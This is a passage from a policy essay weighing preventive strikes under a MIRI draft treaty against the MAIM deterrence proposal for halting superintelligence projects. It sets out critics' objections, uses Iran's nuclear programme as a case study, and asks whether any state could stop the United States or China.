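MIRI's supporters can reply that waiting for a superintelligence to attack would mean waiting until defence was impossible. Some lawyers argue that a threat is imminent when a state has reached its last chance to prevent it. On that view, a strike shortly before a dangerous system was finished might be lawful if the evidence was strong. But the same argument would let a government attack any rival whose future power it feared. Israel claimed self-defence when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the Security Council,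 including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike.

A state's advance consent only slightly strengthens the legal case for using force against it. A party to the MIRI draft treaty would have agreed not to treat a justified strike as aggression, but it could still deny that the strike was justified, and the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. The legal case is weakest against a state that never joined, because that state made no such agreement and could call the same strike an armed attack and claim a right to defend itself.

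The law is more permissive about sabotage that falls short of force. A state may respond to another's breach with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to bring the offender back into compliance. A limited cyber operation against a party that broke the training limit might qualify. A non-party never agreed to the limit, so members would need to show that it had violated some other obligation.

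The Security Council could authorise force without any of these difficulties, because it may act against a threat to peace before an attack is imminent. The United States and China can each veto such a decision.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence that needs no treaty, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one.

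Hendrycks and his co-authors reason that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others. Its rivals cannot trust it to hold back, so they would disable its project before it succeeded. Because each state knows this, it has less reason to seek sole control. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this already describes relations between the leading AI powers, and they recommend that governments work to keep it that way.

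The threat can work only if rivals can see a dangerous project in time, have made clear what they will not tolerate, and can reach the project and damage it without starting a wider war. MAIM's supporters would try to avoid a wider war by using an escalation ladder, which runs from mild interference to severe sabotage and gives the target several chances to stop.

| | MIRI draft treaty, Article XII | MAIM |
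|---|---|---|
| Whose consent does it need? | The parties', but not that of the non-parties it targets | Nobody's |
| What sets it off? | Work towards superintelligence, including any unauthorised run above a published limit | A rival's bid for dominance, as each state judges it |
| Where does the evidence come from? | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | Mostly intelligence agencies, unless states agree to more |
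| Do the states making the threat accept limits themselves? | Yes | Only as far as their rivals can threaten them too |

MAIM's main advantage over an accord is that it does not require consent. An open rejecter can ignore a treaty and turn away inspectors but can still be targeted. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, also present this threat as a route to an accord. They doubt that wary rivals would accept a halt without a way to detect and stop violations, and they expect states under threat to have more reason to accept inspections.

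### What the critics dispute

The sharpest disagreement is over red lines. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that AI improves in small steps, none of which seems worth a war, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. David Abecassis of MIRI objects that such a process might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months or years according to most projections, and that states could agree on an earlier line if it proved faster.

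They add that a threat can work without specifying exactly what would trigger it. American generals have never said which cyberattack on the power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested the limit. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a blackout is sudden and everyone notices it, while a laboratory that lets AI do 60% of its research one year and 80% the next never reaches a point that obviously calls for sabotage.

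AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that because satellites cannot show what a data centre is computing, a government might attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this danger but attribute it to the race itself, since rivals would be just as badly informed without MAIM. That is true, but a doctrine of early sabotage makes a government more likely to act on a mistake.

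Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier data centres are vulnerable to attack because they are huge, give off too much heat to hide underground easily, and belong to companies with lax security. Wildeford and Delaney reply that a determined state could rebuild what it lost, spread training over many sites, or harden its facilities. Both may be right at different times, since data centres are exposed today but a state that expected attacks would have a reason to change that. Supporters of MAIM therefore want governments to agree not to harden their projects, which would again require some trust.

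Another objection is that the penalty may be too small. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argued that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked, so the threat may not persuade it to stop. Under the earlier formula for deterring a cheat, if success is worth 10 and a failed attempt loses only 2 in wasted effort, rivals need a better than 83% chance of stopping the project to deter it. In the earlier example, where failure meant a loss of 30, a 25% chance was enough. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state defying the threat would also have to spend heavily on protection, and that its persistence would reveal its intentions.

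The comparison with nuclear weapons has its own difficulty. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal model of the race to human-level AI, sets out what keeps a nuclear standoff stable. Suppose a first strike would gain the attacker V, costs I to launch, and disarms the enemy with probability π. If it fails, retaliation costs the attacker D. Striking first pays only if V exceeds

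(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

With I = 1 and D = 100, the gain must exceed 910 if the chance of disarming the enemy is 10%, but only about 12 if the chance is 90%. The side that loses an AI race may have no such means of retaliation, and if the winner loses control of its system, the loser suffers as well. Waiting therefore offers little safety, and each side has a reason to race. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because rivals would disable the project before it succeeded.

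Any such attack might still lead to war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might accept some risk of American domination to avoid war, and they might also doubt that domination is coming. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* assigns a probability of about 70% to the premise that China would expect to be disempowered, and argues that even very advanced AI would probably leave dozens of a rival's nuclear warheads usable.

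Some RAND analysts would rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win or slow the race. This plan conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. It would also do little against a superintelligence that nobody controlled, the danger MIRI fears most.

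### Iran before and after the strikes

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Iran is also the clearest recent case of a verified accord that broke down, so it allows a comparison of what inspections and force each achieved.

The 2015 deal limited Iran to 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% that weapons use. Iran removed about 13,000 of its 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. By comparison, Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that the United States and Israel reportedly built, had destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored the enrichment plants and the workshops that made centrifuge parts. If Iran refused them entry to a suspected site, the deal allowed up to 24 days to resolve the dispute, while the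 MIRI draft treaty allows 24 hours.

The deal began to break down before its inspections did. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, the year after the United States withdrew. In 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60% and ended the extra access that the deal had given inspectors, and in 2022 it removed many of their cameras. Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants, and the IAEA estimated that by mid-June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further.

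On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. Israel attacked the next day, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that its inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. Israel and the United States relied on their own judgement and acted without authorisation from the Security Council.

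The strikes badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants. The Pentagon estimated that they had set the programme back by up to two years, while an early American intelligence assessment that leaked to the press put the delay at a few months. The strikes also led Iran to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors left in early July and later returned only to sites that had not been bombed. They could no longer confirm where the uranium enriched to 60% was or how much remained.

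Further pressure made this worse. Iran and the IAEA agreed in September on how inspections might resume. But later that month the European governments brought back UN sanctions, and in November the IAEA's board demanded more information. Iran then declared the September agreement void.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, while American and Iranian officials were negotiating. The attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Trump urged Iranians to take over their government. When the attack began, inspectors had not returned to the bombed enrichment plants or accounted for the uranium. Article XII of the MIRI draft treaty would forbid using an attack to change a regime, but the Iranian case shows how quickly a campaign against a weapons programme can come to include that aim.

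The deal had held Iran's stock of enriched uranium far below the amount needed for a bomb while inspectors watched, whereas the strikes of 2025 left a larger and more dangerous stock that nobody could locate. Supporters of force can point out that Iran had not tested a nuclear weapon by then, and nobody knows what it would have done without the strikes.

An attack on an AI project could have a similar result. Bombs can destroy chips, which inspectors can count, but a trained model is a file that its owner can copy elsewhere beforehand. After the attack, the owner would probably expel any inspectors and scatter its remaining hardware. If the attackers had chosen their targets from a register of declared sites, other states would be less willing to declare their own.

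An accord could reduce that fear by protecting declared sites from attack for as long as inspectors had full access. India and Pakistan made a simpler agreement in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. This protection would give an open rejecter a reason to admit inspectors even if it refused every other limit. It would also protect some projects that the members would rather stop, so they might offer it only to sites that stayed below an agreed level of danger.

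### Who could stop the United States or China

Most countries could not stop an American or Chinese project by force. The United States and China could probably each sabotage some of the other's data centres, and Russia might try as well. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI programme might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals in other ways. But any of these attacks would risk nuclear retaliation.

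Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how dangerous the project is. Suppose it has a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe, and an attack has a 60% chance of stopping it for good. The attack then removes 6 percentage points of risk, so it does more harm than good if it has more than a 6% chance of starting an equally terrible war. If the intelligence behind the attack is only 50% likely to be right, the break-even chance of war falls to 3%. Someone who shares MIRI's view might put the chance of catastrophe at 90% and, with reliable intelligence, accept up to a 54% chance of war. An attack that only delays the project is worth less on either estimate, unless governments use the time to reach an agreement.

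The voting rules would be little more effective than force against the United States or China. Even if the council in the MIRI draft treaty outvoted either country, its members would still have to decide whether to fight a nuclear power. On the two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose, either country could refuse to condemn itself. In practice, Article XII would threaten weaker states far more than the two most likely to build superintelligence. Governments that object to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's special treatment of five nuclear powers would have the same complaint here.

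Even if nobody can credibly threaten a superpower, an accord can give other countries more warning. Scher and colleagues chose to leave AI chips in place so that people could keep using existing AI, but they admit that a country that abandoned their plan might build a dangerous system before anyone could respond. If the members dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. As a compromise, members could dismantle only some of the chips, or the United States and China could keep some of theirs in other countries, where either government could have them switched off.

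These measures need American and Chinese consent at the start, and neither country can be forced or threatened into renewing it. An accord between them would last only while each government thought racing was worse for itself than restraint. Members could influence that judgement with evidence of danger, reliable inspections and the benefits of staying in.
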